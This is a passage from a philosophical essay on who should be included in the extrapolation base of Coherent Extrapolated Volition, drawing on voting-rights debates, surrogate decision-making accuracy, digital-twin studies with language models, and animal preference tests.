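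The jury theorem therefore gives very little support to competence limits on an extrapolation base. Idealisation supplies whatever facts there are to find, and where there are none, nobody's volition is more accurate than anybody else's. People who believe in moral truths that humans can get wrong will not accept the second claim. They could still worry that some minds would end up further from the truth than others, however much they learned.

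Part of Brennan's argument also survives, because his competence principle rules out decisions by morally unreasonable people as well as by ignorant ones. The jury that convicted a man for being a Muslim might have understood the evidence. If more knowledge and reflection would not have changed the jurors' minds, their extrapolated volitions could be as dangerous to other people as their votes. The argument from harm is then about their character, and it applies to clever adults at least as much as to six-year-olds.

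### A test that every adult fails

CEV applies the competence argument to every living adult, since Yudkowsky's objection to a direct vote is that people's decisions are "incoherent with their volitions". Fred wants the diamond but asks for box A, which is empty, and a vote would record what he asked for. A professor of constitutional law would have much the same problem if someone asked her how a superintelligence should arrange the solar system.

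Weinstock (2021), in *What's So Funny about Voting Rights for Children?*, argues that a case against letting children vote must not rely on harmful effects that would also disqualify some adults. Most of the usual arguments struggle to meet this requirement. CEV meets it by ruling out direct votes from all adults as well. Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as a recognised but dangerous exception to his rule that friends should accept each other's decisions. CEV extends that exception to the whole human species.

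Yudkowsky expects the limit on direct voting to be temporary. In his scheme a person's actual decision already counts for something, but the AI may override it if the person would predictably be horrified later. As people become wiser, their decisions should come closer to their extrapolated volitions, until counting either gives the same result. Direct voting would then return when people are "grown enough" to handle it, without anyone having to set a date or an age. Yudkowsky includes himself, saying he needs to make his own decisions so that someday he can "grow up and vote".

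If nobody passes the test, competence can't explain why the base includes some people and not others. A six-year-old presumably needs more extrapolation than a professor does. But Yudkowsky thinks that even if a crash course succeeded, Fred, an adult, would need years before he could write the AI's code, so the difference between the child and the professor may be small compared with how much extrapolation both need.

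Brennan, a leading advocate of competence tests, also sees no need to exclude anyone once the count corrects for ignorance. In later work he describes a voting scheme that López-Guerra (2021) calls the "simulated oracle". Everyone says what they want, gives some facts about themselves and takes a short quiz on politics. Statisticians then estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been well informed. Brennan would let everybody take part, even children.

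López-Guerra compares the oracle with his own "enfranchisement lottery", in which citizens drawn at random would study the issues and then vote on behalf of everyone. The lottery would make a few real people more competent, whereas the oracle would only estimate what groups of similar people would choose if they were more competent. CEV would try to make such an estimate for each mind, which is far more ambitious and far harder to check.

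### Shaping a mind instead of steering a vote

Democracies also exclude people whose votes someone else might control. Mráz uses an electorate of three to explain whom such control harms. A manipulates B, while C neither manipulates anyone nor is manipulated. A then decides two votes and C decides one, so the main victim is C, who has lost equal power even though nobody tampered with C's vote. Mráz means only non-rational persuasion. If A had convinced B with good reasons, B's vote would still be B's own.

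When B is only modelled, B casts no ballot that A could steer. The AI infers B's wishes from a model of B's mind, and if B believes something only because A said so, more knowledge may remove the belief. Modelling B also has an advantage over letting other people vote for B. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *What Is Voting For?*, defend giving parents extra votes to cast for their minor children. Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, objects that parents today differ politically from their children and so would not represent them well. A model of a child would at least be based on the child's own mind.

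But A can influence B before B is modelled. A father who wants his daughter's extrapolated volition to resemble his own can raise her so that it does. Facts and arguments could correct what he taught her about a rival family, but they may do much less to change what he taught her to love or find disgusting. Yudkowsky wants each person's standards to determine which of their desires count, and her father will have shaped those standards too.

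Upbringing shapes votes in elections too, and we don't call it fraud when a farmer's daughter votes like a farmer. Stephanopoulos's point about parents and children suggests that parents' influence has limits. Still, an AI that read minds directly would give people a new motive to shape minds. A government that expected such an AI next year would have a strong reason to start a propaganda campaign this year, and a secret ballot would not protect against it. Yudkowsky noticed a smaller version of this temptation in himself. He would like his personal choices to affect the extrapolation, but not in any way that might tempt him to manipulate his own extrapolated vote.

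People could also try to add members to the base. If it includes every living human with equal weight, a movement can increase its share by having more children. In elections, this takes about eighteen years to add voters, but a newborn would count in an extrapolation base at once. If the base admitted artificial minds, someone with enough computers could add a million sympathetic members in an afternoon.

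The worry about controlled votes therefore survives, but it no longer supports excluding people whom others might control. The daughter hasn't done anything wrong, and excluding her would not stop propaganda aimed at adults. It would make more sense to fix the base at a date nobody could know in advance, and to have the AI discount wishes that a person would disown if they learned how somebody had planted them. Neither measure would work against a father who raised his daughter to be glad of her upbringing.

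### No burden and no ballot

The argument that voting would burden children with responsibility is the weakest of the four when people are only modelled. Fred makes no decision when an AI models him, so it would be absurd to blame him if the AI then did something terrible. Yudkowsky says that until direct voting begins, responsibility for particular choices within CEV would be hard to trace, since perhaps no human being ever intended them. He readily assigns responsibility for the project as a whole to its programmers and donors.

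Modelling could impose other burdens. The AI might need a complete readout of a person's brain, which is more intrusive than asking for a name and address at a polling station. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might also be a person, with experiences of its own. Yudkowsky accepts that this is a real problem, and notes that forbidding such detailed models would limit how well an AI could predict individuals and might bias the result in ways that are hard to foresee. If modelling a frightened person meant creating a second one, it would be wrong whether that person was a child or an adult. This is therefore an objection to a method of modelling people, and it does not support a competence limit.

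López-Guerra's test of franchise capacity, the ability to experience the good of having a vote, gives strange results if we apply it directly to an extrapolation base. Fred can't be proud of being in a base he has never heard of, or insulted at being left out. On a strict reading he fails the test, and so would a professor if the AI's builders kept their project secret, even though the outcome would affect both of them enormously.

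The relevant benefit is living in a world that suits you better, which a newborn can experience. The Arbital entry gives this as one of its reasons for including very young children and uncontacted tribes, who will live in the future that the AI shapes. It also says that their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them, but this reason is weaker because it gives no grounds for including an orphan.

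Almost every living human is capable of having a better life, so very little of this argument remains when that is the relevant benefit. A person must still have some volition for the AI to model, but this requirement concerns what is in the person's mind, not what they can enjoy or do.

### The competence of the modeller

Brennan's competence principle applies to anyone who makes important decisions for other people. If voters no longer decide, it applies to the AI and its builders. An AI that acted on careless models of people would wrong all of them even if it happened to get their wishes right, just as the doctor in Brennan's example wrongs the patient by consulting a witchdoctor.

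Yudkowsky is aware of this. He points out that a programmer could write a procedure that imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant, decoded the waving of its leaves, and called the result Fred's volition, though it would be no such thing. He proposes several safeguards. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. A "Last Judge" might review the outcome before the AI acts, with the power to approve or veto it but not to change it. The builders should not trust any part of the system until they have seen it work better than they do.

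These safeguards might catch a disaster, but they are less likely to catch a bias against a small group. CEV requires an estimate of what a population wants, so Yudkowsky thinks quite crude models of individuals might be enough. The AI might be 99% confident, for example, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. Random errors about individuals would largely cancel out in such an estimate, but errors that all lean the same way would not. If the AI had learned about human minds mainly from articulate adults, it might use what they tend to want to fill the gaps in its model of a man who cannot speak. His own wishes would then be left out, even though he was officially in the base.

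A man whom the AI modelled badly would also have no way of finding out. Alajos Kiss knew that Hungary had taken away his vote, and he took his government to court. The badly modelled man would have no official refusal to show a judge. If the extrapolation were short, the AI could explain the result and ask whether he agreed, but this works only for people who can follow the explanation. The people the AI is most likely to model badly may therefore be the least able to correct it.

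Somebody must also decide what counts as an improvement to a mind. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an invented word, "flongy". You can't define it by asking what definition you would choose if you were flongier, because you would already need a definition to know what "flongier" means. The same problem arises with "wiser". He proposes starting with relatively clear changes, such as more knowledge and faster thinking, and asking the improved model of a person what wisdom is. The AI can then make the model wiser in that sense and ask again.

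The programmers still have to write the first definition. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. Cook's objection that any definition of "political maturity" would favour somebody's idea of good judgement applies here too. Officials who ran literacy tests in the American South had power over who could vote, while the programmers would have some power over what everybody's wishes turned into, including the wishes of people who would have passed any test.

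Yudkowsky would limit how much choice the programmers have. If the first extrapolation came out badly, he would let them try again perhaps three times in all, but he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen versions, because looking for the one that suited them best would be gerrymandering. This restriction on later attempts is sensible, but it doesn't correct any bias the programmers unknowingly bring to the first.

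### Leaving people out for not caring

Even perfect modelling could produce a horrible result, which the Arbital entry calls the "selfish bastards" problem. In its example, 90% of people would still want, after any reasonable idealisation, to be able to create artificial people and hurt them. They would insist on rights for themselves and want this power so much that the other 10% could not outbid them.

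In 2004 Yudkowsky thought it too dangerous to adjust the scheme in order to rule out such results. The later Arbital entry suggests a procedure for dealing with them:

1. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone on Earth, but does not act on it yet.
2. It separately extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. This group can only approve or reject the first result.
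3. If the group rejects it, the AI starts again with all existing humans. This time it discards every extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's volitions and welfare.
4. The contributors approve or reject the new result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The third step excludes people for a reason unrelated to competence. By that stage, everyone has been modelled as knowing all the relevant facts and having considered the arguments, and the AI drops those who still don't care about anyone else. This is a little like taking the vote from prisoners, but prisoners are usually judged for something they have done, whereas the AI judges people by what an idealised version of them *would* do with absolute power. It might keep a lifelong bully whose idealised self would be kind and exclude a gentle neighbour whose idealised self would not.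 The entry describes removing parts of the extrapolation, so someone with mixed motives might lose only some of their influence.

The entry defends this as poetic justice. If people think it is fine to act unilaterally without caring about others, they can't consistently complain when others unilaterally leave them out. But this only answers complaints from the excluded people themselves. As we saw with franchise capacity, a person can lack grounds for complaint without anyone else having a good reason to exclude her. The stronger reason to exclude these people is that their volitions would harm the artificial people, who are not in the base and have no say.

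Character may also be harder to separate from competence than it seems. A six-month-old baby doesn't care about other people's welfare because she can't yet. Yudkowsky suspects that extrapolating an infant's volition only from what is in her mind now might produce something very unlike a human adult. If the AI extrapolated her that way, the fallback might remove her for selfishness when she had only lacked time to grow up. A filter for character is therefore safe for babies only if the idealisation first gives them a fair chance to develop character.

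The contributors' veto also departs from equality. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky said the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Under the later procedure, only they and their backers could reject the result. The entry's defence is that they can't rewrite the outcome in their own favour, and that fairness does not require people to build something they would regret having built. That seems reasonable up to a point, but property qualifications also gave people a say in proportion to what they had put in.

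### What people lose by not voting

Some reasons for giving people the vote depend on their doing something themselves, so these also fail when people are only modelled. Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, criticises letting parents vote on behalf of their children on the ground that voting is a collective act through which a community makes its choices, and that each voter has a duty to vote for what she thinks best for everyone. On this view, a parent can choose a child's doctor but can't vote on her behalf. An AI can't either, because even if it predicted what she would judge best for the community, she would not have made that judgement.

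Yudkowsky claims that CEV would keep humanity in charge of its own destiny. One of his readers, Samantha Atkins, objected that it would be an alien gift that fixed what humanity could not, and asked why people should not improve themselves instead. He replied that human programmers and donors would have built the system and intended its results, so humanity would still be solving its own problems. This gives very little self-government to the billions of people who neither built the system nor intended its results. They would not have made the decisions themselves, even if the system accurately predicted what they would decide and they would agree with all of it.

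People also vote partly to take a public stand or to show that they belong, and being modelled lets them do neither. Mráz argues that symbolic considerations of this kind make only a fairly weak case for giving the vote to people below a minimal level of competence. But being left out would still be an insult, even though the people included wouldn't do anything either. For example, a government would insult people with Down's syndrome if it announced that its AI would model everyone except them.

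The argument from civic education does not survive. Cook wanted children to vote partly because voting would teach them to be citizens. An AI might simulate fifty years of growth in its model of a six-year-old girl, but the girl herself would learn nothing. Yudkowsky has a related worry that adults who could consult their extrapolated volitions might stop working out their own philosophies. He would therefore prefer the AI to keep its reasoning private, provide emergency help, and perhaps set a few background rules.

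That would leave many decisions to people, who would presumably still hold elections on them. The usual arguments about voting ages and mental capacity would continue much as before. Including a sixteen-year-old in the extrapolation base would not make up for her having no vote on her town's bus service.

These losses are also unequal. An adult who exchanged a vote for a place in an extrapolation base would give up a small but real share in governing, while a young child would give up nothing because she has no vote.

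### Protection and equal standing

Self-government, expression and civic education can't help us decide who should be in the extrapolation base, because being included doesn't give anyone these benefits. Two other reasons for inclusion don't require people to do anything. People whose wishes count are more likely to have their interests protected, and leaving someone out treats her as less than an equal.

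Protection is at least as strong a reason here as it is in elections. Stephanopoulos agrees with Kleinfeld and Sachs that politicians distort policy when they ignore children's preferences. Leaving children out of an extrapolation base could distort its results in the same way, and more severely. Politicians can at least be shamed by press criticism or moved by a child they meet, whereas an AI that acted only on the volitions in its base would help children only as far as the people in that base would want it to.

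But protecting the child doesn't require including her in the base. A good guardian, or an AI with a rule about children's welfare, might look after her just as well. Her own inclusion matters because of her equal standing. Kleinfeld and Sachs say that all four participants in their exchange with Fishkin and Stephanopoulos regard children as members of the American political community "if anyone is". Elections can exclude some members without openly denying their equality, on the grounds that they are not yet able to do what voters do. That justification doesn't apply to CEV, because nobody in the base has to do anything and nobody is competent enough to vote directly. If the AI still left out the six-year-old, the most natural explanation would be that her wishes mattered less.

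Equal standing is therefore a stronger argument for including people in an extrapolation base than for giving them the vote. It doesn't guarantee them equal influence, because CEV gives more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak, muddled ones, and a small child's wishes may be very muddled. The two reasons together also don't show that an AI should act on extrapolated volitions. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could agree that every child belongs in any extrapolation base and still prefer an election.

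## What must a mind have before its volition can be modelled?

A being needs no competence to belong to an extrapolation base, but it does need some wishes. An AI could not work out what a stone would want if the stone knew more, because a stone has no wishes. A professor has many, and somewhere between the two there may be a new threshold that would decide who counts, as competence does in electoral law.

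### From a starting mind to a wish

The example of Fred and the diamond works well because Fred's mind already contains nearly everything the AI needs. The AI adds one fact, and Fred's own desire then determines the answer. Two engineers who modelled him separately would get the same result.

A six-month-old baby is crying because she has an ear infection. The modeller starts with a mind that contains pain and perhaps a wish to be held. Before adding the fact that a bitter medicine would cure her, the modeller must add the concepts of medicine and of tomorrow, which she lacks. To let her weigh arguments, the modeller must give her a language and some sense of what makes an argument good. Reflection is harder still, because a baby has no view about which of her desires should count.

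The finished model wants the medicine. Almost any mind built up in this way would want it too, so the result depends at least as much on the additions as on the baby. That does no harm here, because everybody agrees about the medicine, but it matters when modellers could reasonably differ. Starting from the same baby, they could simulate a childhood in a fishing village and get a model that is devout and attached to its neighbours, or simulate one in a capital city and get a model that wants neither religion nor neighbours.

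An adult's volition can also be hard to extrapolate. Yudkowsky expects that Fred's possible future selves would write different code for an AI, and the order in which someone hears two good arguments may affect which one she ends up trusting. Yudkowsky's measure of spread is meant to register such cases. Fred's volition has a lot of spread on the design of an AI and almost none on whether a machine should turn the solar system into paperclips. A baby's volition has a lot of spread on nearly everything except food, comfort and company.

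It therefore seems better to apply the threshold to one question at a time. A mind has a volition about a question if it contains enough for any competent modeller to reach the same answer. By this test, a baby has a volition about pain but not about how people should settle other planets. She could be among those whose volitions the AI extrapolates and still have no influence on most of its decisions.

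### Infants, brain damage and Alzheimer's disease

Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2004, while explaining why an AI should not simply grant each individual's extrapolated wish. He asked what would happen to infants and to people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. If the AI extrapolated each of them separately, he thought, they might lack "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued", as most other people would understand rescue. The idea that a baby will become a human adult comes from her genes and her parents, and is not in her own psychology at six months. An AI that only made her present mind more powerful might produce a kind of super-infant, with great abilities and no interest in growing up.

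He suggests that humanity might define a range of "satisficing initial mind states", or minds good enough to start from, and require every other mind to grow into one of them first. For example, a six-year-old would have to become an 18-year-old before deciding how to develop further. This is a competence threshold, set in the example at the usual voting age of 18. Unlike a voting age, it comes with an obligation to bring everyone up to it.

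Yudkowsky doesn't insist on the idea. He can imagine a distant civilisation that finds super-infants unremarkable and asks what right anyone has to judge them. He would leave the choice to the combined volition of humanity, because a collective scheme can later give individuals their own way, while a scheme of separate individual wishes could never revise the rules between individuals. But he thinks that pulling infants off their course to adulthood would be "following philosophy off a cliff". He openly admits that other people have to supply the direction in which a baby's model should grow.

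Imagining that the person grows up is a natural remedy for infancy, but a less natural one for the other conditions on his list. A woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease has already been an adult with settled opinions. The AI could start from her mind as it was ten years ago, as it is today, or as it would be after an imaginary repair, and these starting points might lead to different answers about whether doctors should prolong her life. A man whose brain was damaged before birth has no earlier, undamaged mind to start from. The modeller would have to invent most of his life history to say what he would want with a different brain.

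Medical ethics has a similar practice called substituted judgement, in which someone decides for a patient by asking what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits it into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this decision should be followed. The usual justification, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, is respect for the patient's former autonomy, because the decision follows values the patient held when last able to decide. The woman with Alzheimer's disease once had that autonomy, but the baby and the man never did, so the justification fails for them, and the counterfactual question may not have a definite answer either.

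### Worms, dogs and sentience

Some sceptics think it makes no sense to ask for a dog's extrapolated volition. Part of Yudkowsky's definition is that the AI should extrapolate us as we wish it to, and a dog has no wishes about extrapolation. A worm is a harder case because it is unclear whether it turns away from acid to avoid the acid, the damage or the sensation. Only a creature with thoughts about its own aims could settle that, and such a creature would no longer be much like a worm. A milder objection is that extrapolating a worm would be possible but pointless, because its goals would hardly change however much the AI added to its mind.

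Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that the base should include every present and future sentient being, meaning any being that can have experiences that feel good or bad. He replies to sceptics that any sentient being has goals, since it at least wants good experiences and wants to be free of bad ones. Many animals cannot reflect on their values, but he points out that no human can work out her own extrapolated volition either, and that the idealisation would supply the missing abilities in both cases. He also sees no reason why an AI that could model human minds in enough detail should fail with simpler ones.

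The comparison with humans is a good answer to anyone who would exclude dogs just because they cannot reflect, since newborn babies can't either. But the professor, who lacks the time, facts and intelligence to finish reflecting, still has opinions about how to reflect well, and the AI can use them as a guide. The dog has no such opinions, so the AI would have to choose a standard of good reflection for it. A simple mind is also harder to idealise, though it may be easier to copy, because it contains less that would favour one result over another.

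Moret accepts that an extrapolated squirrel might have weird preferences and that nobody has any idea what they would be. He says this is no reason to exclude squirrels. That seems right, but it does give us reason to doubt that those preferences would belong to the squirrel.

His claim about goals is more successful, and it gives a low threshold that is fairly easy to state. He lowers it further by including anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because some chance of harm is worse than none. This threshold determines which beings deserve consideration, but not how much an AI could learn from each of them. If a worm is sentient, it may want only for some unpleasant sensation to end. That wish is worth counting, but we could discover it without idealising the worm.

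### Does the improved self speak for the original?

Philosophers debated idealised selves well before CEV. On ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for her. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether such an adviser could exist. She would have to know what every life open to her would be like from the inside, but one person can't hold all of that knowledge. Someone who has sampled hundreds of lives, for example, can't also know what it is like to live quietly in one village and never know anything else. Sobel also warns that the adviser might regard the ordinary person's life much as we would regard our own after a severe brain injury, and decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

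Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) focuses more on the adviser's authority. How people respond to information depends on what they are like, and anyone able to take in so many lives would have a different personality from the woman she is supposed to advise. It is then unclear why the adviser's reactions should settle what is good for that woman.

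These objections get stronger as the starting mind gets simpler. A professor who has read more is recognisably the same professor, but a dog that can assess arguments about how it should live has lost most of what made certain things good for it as a dog. Sobel's warning is especially worrying for a man with a profound cognitive disability, because he may enjoy his life a great deal and a brilliant version of him might still dismiss it as worthless.

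Moret answers a related objection from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that quickly replacing present humanity's values with those of its extrapolated version would amount to replacing us. Moret replies that the AI would alter only its models of people, not the people themselves. He also welcomes the distance between present and extrapolated values, because it would have been a tragedy for an AI to enforce medieval values for ever, and our own values can probably be improved too. His reply addresses the fear that people would cease to exist, but it doesn't answer Rosati, because the AI would act on the values of the altered models and the unaltered people would have to live with the results.

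A modeller could try to limit the alteration. Moret borrows from Nick Bostrom some conditions under which a greatly enhanced person would still be the same person. The changes must be gradual, the person must keep her old abilities, memories and many of her relationships, and she must freely choose each step. A modeller could apply these conditions when simulating a professor. But a baby has few memories to keep and can't choose any steps, and for animals Moret replaces free choice with the weaker condition that the process should not undermine their control over their lives. So the conditions restrict the modeller least for babies and animals, whose minds would need the most alteration.

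Yudkowsky's rule of trusting distant extrapolations more as warnings than as instructions might also help. An AI could heed an idealised squirrel's objections and ignore its ambitions. This would prevent some disasters, but the AI would count only the positive wishes the squirrel already has.

### Interests instead of volitions

An AI could avoid much of this by modelling the squirrel's interests, meaning what is good for it, whether or not any version of it would ask for that. Moret switches rather freely between interests and volitions. He quotes Seth Baum's list of decisions that designers cannot leave to the AI: whose views to include, how to identify those views, and how to combine them. Moret inserts "[or morally relevant interests]" after each mention of views. This changes how an AI would identify what it is looking for, because it can learn about a volition by studying a mind, but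 to learn about interests it also needs a theory of what is good for that kind of creature.

On most theories, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion has an interest in surviving, but his volition may be to refuse even after he has heard every medical fact. An AI that considered only his interests would override the conviction he has organised his life around. This problem does not arise with a newborn who needs a transfusion, because a newborn has no convictions.

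Yudkowsky has another reason for preferring volitions. Human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, and programmers who wrote down ten important values would lose everything else. He mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all harm and take away their liberty. A list of a squirrel's interests could go wrong in the same way. A squirrel that had food, warmth and safety in a small cage might still be missing something. The list for a squirrel is presumably shorter than ours, but squirrels can't tell the programmers what they left out.

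For the simplest minds, interests still look like the better guide. Whoever lists a squirrel's interests has to state a theory of what is good for squirrels, which other people can then criticise. A model of a super-squirrel depends on much the same theory, but the theory is hidden in the choice of upgrades and the output looks like the squirrel's own wish. The case for interests weakens as minds get richer, because there is more in them for an outside theory of their good to override. An AI could also use both wishes and interests for one individual. It might follow a small boy's wishes about which grandmother he visits and his interests about vaccination.

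### How well do relatives predict patients' choices?

An AI's model of a person might be wrong, so somebody would need a way to check it. The closest thing to a long record of such checks comes from hospitals, where relatives or other surrogates often decide for patients who can't. The best-known summary is a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same team, describes the review's method and results. In each of 16 studies, patients imagined a situation in which they could not speak for themselves, such as a coma from which they would probably never wake, and said whether they would want a given treatment. Their surrogates separately guessed their answers. Over 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were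 right about 68% of the time.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that reflects what most Americans want and uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, who included husbands, wives and children, were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were easier than average, which is probably why both figures exceed 68%.

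A study of imagined strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how a high score can hide this. Surrogates correctly predicted whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of cases. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates said their patient would. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who did not want it. Assigning the same predictions to patients at random would still have been right about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa, the usual correction for chance, is the improvement on chance divided by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect.

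Results for dementia are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. It is unclear whether discussing preferences helps much. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates did no better after explicit discussions, or when the patient had chosen them. *I Wish I Knew* cites research on couples with similar findings, although a 1994 study in the dementia review found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate.

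All these patients were well enough to answer because, as Shalowitz and colleagues admit, researchers can't discover what people want while they are incapacitated and have to ask them beforehand. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients also change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A surrogate who correctly remembers what her father said at 70 might therefore be wrong about what he would want at 80.

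### Digital twins

Language models can now attempt the same task on a much wider range of questions. The best-known experiment is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also played economic games for real money and filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes. A language model then read each person's material and tried to answer as that person would. Two weeks later the participants answered the questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

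The original version reported an accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, measured relative to people's own consistency. This is a common way of scoring these simulations, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains it. A score of 100% would mean that the simulation predicted people's answers as well as they repeated them two weeks later. In a revised version, Park and colleagues used the recent model Claude Opus 5.5 and gave the raw figures. The last column here is calculated by dividing those figures.

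| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys together | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most popular answer would score 75%, which makes a score of 85% much less impressive. But the simulations did pick up something individual. With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time.

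The simulations did worse at predicting behaviour in the economic games, where none of them beat the assumption that everyone would choose like the average participant. Simulations built from demographics were even slightly better at telling generous people from selfish ones than those built from full interviews and surveys. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is involved. This is a serious problem for extrapolating volitions, because what people want can be very different from what they say they want.

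Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered over 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or accept an algorithm's hiring decision. They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographic information scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

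The twins did better at ranking people, for example by how keen they would be to share the article, but the average correlation with the real answers was still only about 0.2. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to represent. The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and they tended to give the right answer to factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong.

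That last fault matters, even though extrapolation is supposed to add knowledge, because the knowledge was already in what was meant to be a faithful copy of the starting mind. If an AI can't represent what someone doesn't know, it can't work out how learning it would change her.

The two projects are hard to compare directly. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers about attitudes, which their interviews and surveys had covered in a general way, while Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar situations. The models also differed, although Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.232. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, rich personal material shrank the gaps between education and income groups until they were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. So some of the faults may disappear with better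 models and more data. Other recent work is less encouraging. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality scores and found that they often achieved low average error only by staying close to what is typical. *Synthetic Personalities* mentions a benchmark on which telling an ordinary chat model to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about that person.

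Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalized patient preference predictors (P4s) face a dilemma. If a patient's emails contain evidence of what she would want, doctors can read the emails. If they contain none, the model will produce a plausible answer based, at best, on what people like her tend to want. The results from Park and colleagues suggest a middle case. Their interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten more. For example, a full-time student probably has no boss. Marchegiani's second point seems right for the remaining half or so.

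All these experiments compare a prediction with what somebody said or did. They test the AI's model of the starting mind but not the idealisation, because nobody's idealised self exists to compare with the prediction. Researchers could test short extrapolations, for example by predicting how a month's course on nuclear power would change people's opinions of it. I know of no way to test a simulation of fifty years of growth, even for a professor.

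### People who can never answer

Suppose the AI models a man who has had a profound cognitive disability since birth and has never used language. It has no interview with him to work from, and he will never fill in a survey that could test its predictions. His sister could say whether the model seemed like him, but even if she thought it did, she and the AI might be making the same mistake.

The tests of digital twins add to the worry that an AI would fill such gaps with other people's wishes. The twins that Peng and colleagues built tended towards the generic model even though each had over 500 answers from a real person. A model with no such answers would have little else to rely on. A good average score for the whole population would hide this, just as 96% accuracy hid the four stroke patients whose refusals their surrogates missed.

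The man's behaviour still gives some evidence of what he likes. He may relax when a certain carer arrives, turn away from loud rooms and reach for the same piece of music every evening. People who know him well can notice this, and an AI that watched him might notice more. The AI would then have good grounds for saying what he likes now, but almost none for saying what he would want if he understood what a superintelligence was.

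The AI could treat his volition on such matters as unknown, but then he would have very little influence on them. Or it could assume he wants what people typically want, which would appear to give him more influence but would actually give typical people an extra vote. The first option is more honest, but it is fair to him only if the AI gives proper weight to what it does know about him, including that he hates loud rooms.

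### What animals can show by choosing

Animals can't answer questions either, but researchers can give them choices. In a simple preference test, a hen can walk onto either of two kinds of floor, and the experimenter records how long she spends on each. The experimenter can then put a door in front of the floor she prefers and make the door heavier until she gives up. How hard she pushes, compared with how hard she pushes for food, gives a rough measure of how much she wants the floor. The experimenter can repeat the test two weeks later, as Park and colleagues did with their survey. Carers can offer similar choices to people who don't speak.

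Such tests can therefore provide a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, which is part of what was missing for the man. If a model of a hen predicts that she will choose straw and she keeps choosing wire, the model needs correcting.

Choice tests work best for wants that an animal can satisfy on the spot. A dog will eagerly eat chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, but this doesn't show that it would still want the chocolate if it knew. No one can explain poison to a dog. But an animal can learn from experience, so an experimenter could let it find out what follows from each option and then see whether it chooses differently. This would be a modest form of idealisation that adds experience instead of facts and arguments, and researchers could check its results against the animal's real behaviour. It is useless where the consequences are deadly, as with chocolate, or take years to appear.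 An animal's habits may also mislead it in surroundings unlike those its species evolved in, so a fish that looks after itself well in a river may kill itself in a tank.

The tests are also of little use for comparing one animal with another. How hard a hen pushes on a door can be compared with how hard she pushes for food, but not directly with how strongly a person wants something, so an AI that combined their volitions would need some other way to weigh them. Each test is limited to the options the experimenter thought to offer, so a hen choosing between floors in a shed can't show whether she would rather live outside it.

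## Is it enough if those included care about those left out?

If enough people in an extrapolation base want hens to live well, an AI that acts on their volitions will give a hen a better floor even if she isn't in the base. Those people are included directly, because the AI models their own wishes, while the hen is included only indirectly, because she counts only as far as they care about her.

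Indirect inclusion avoids most of the difficulties with simple minds, since nobody has to work out what an idealised hen would want. CEV starts with existing humans, so it initially includes animals, the dead and people who don't exist yet only indirectly. Starting with adults only, an option the philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered, would put children in the same position.

### If including them is right, won't people choose it?

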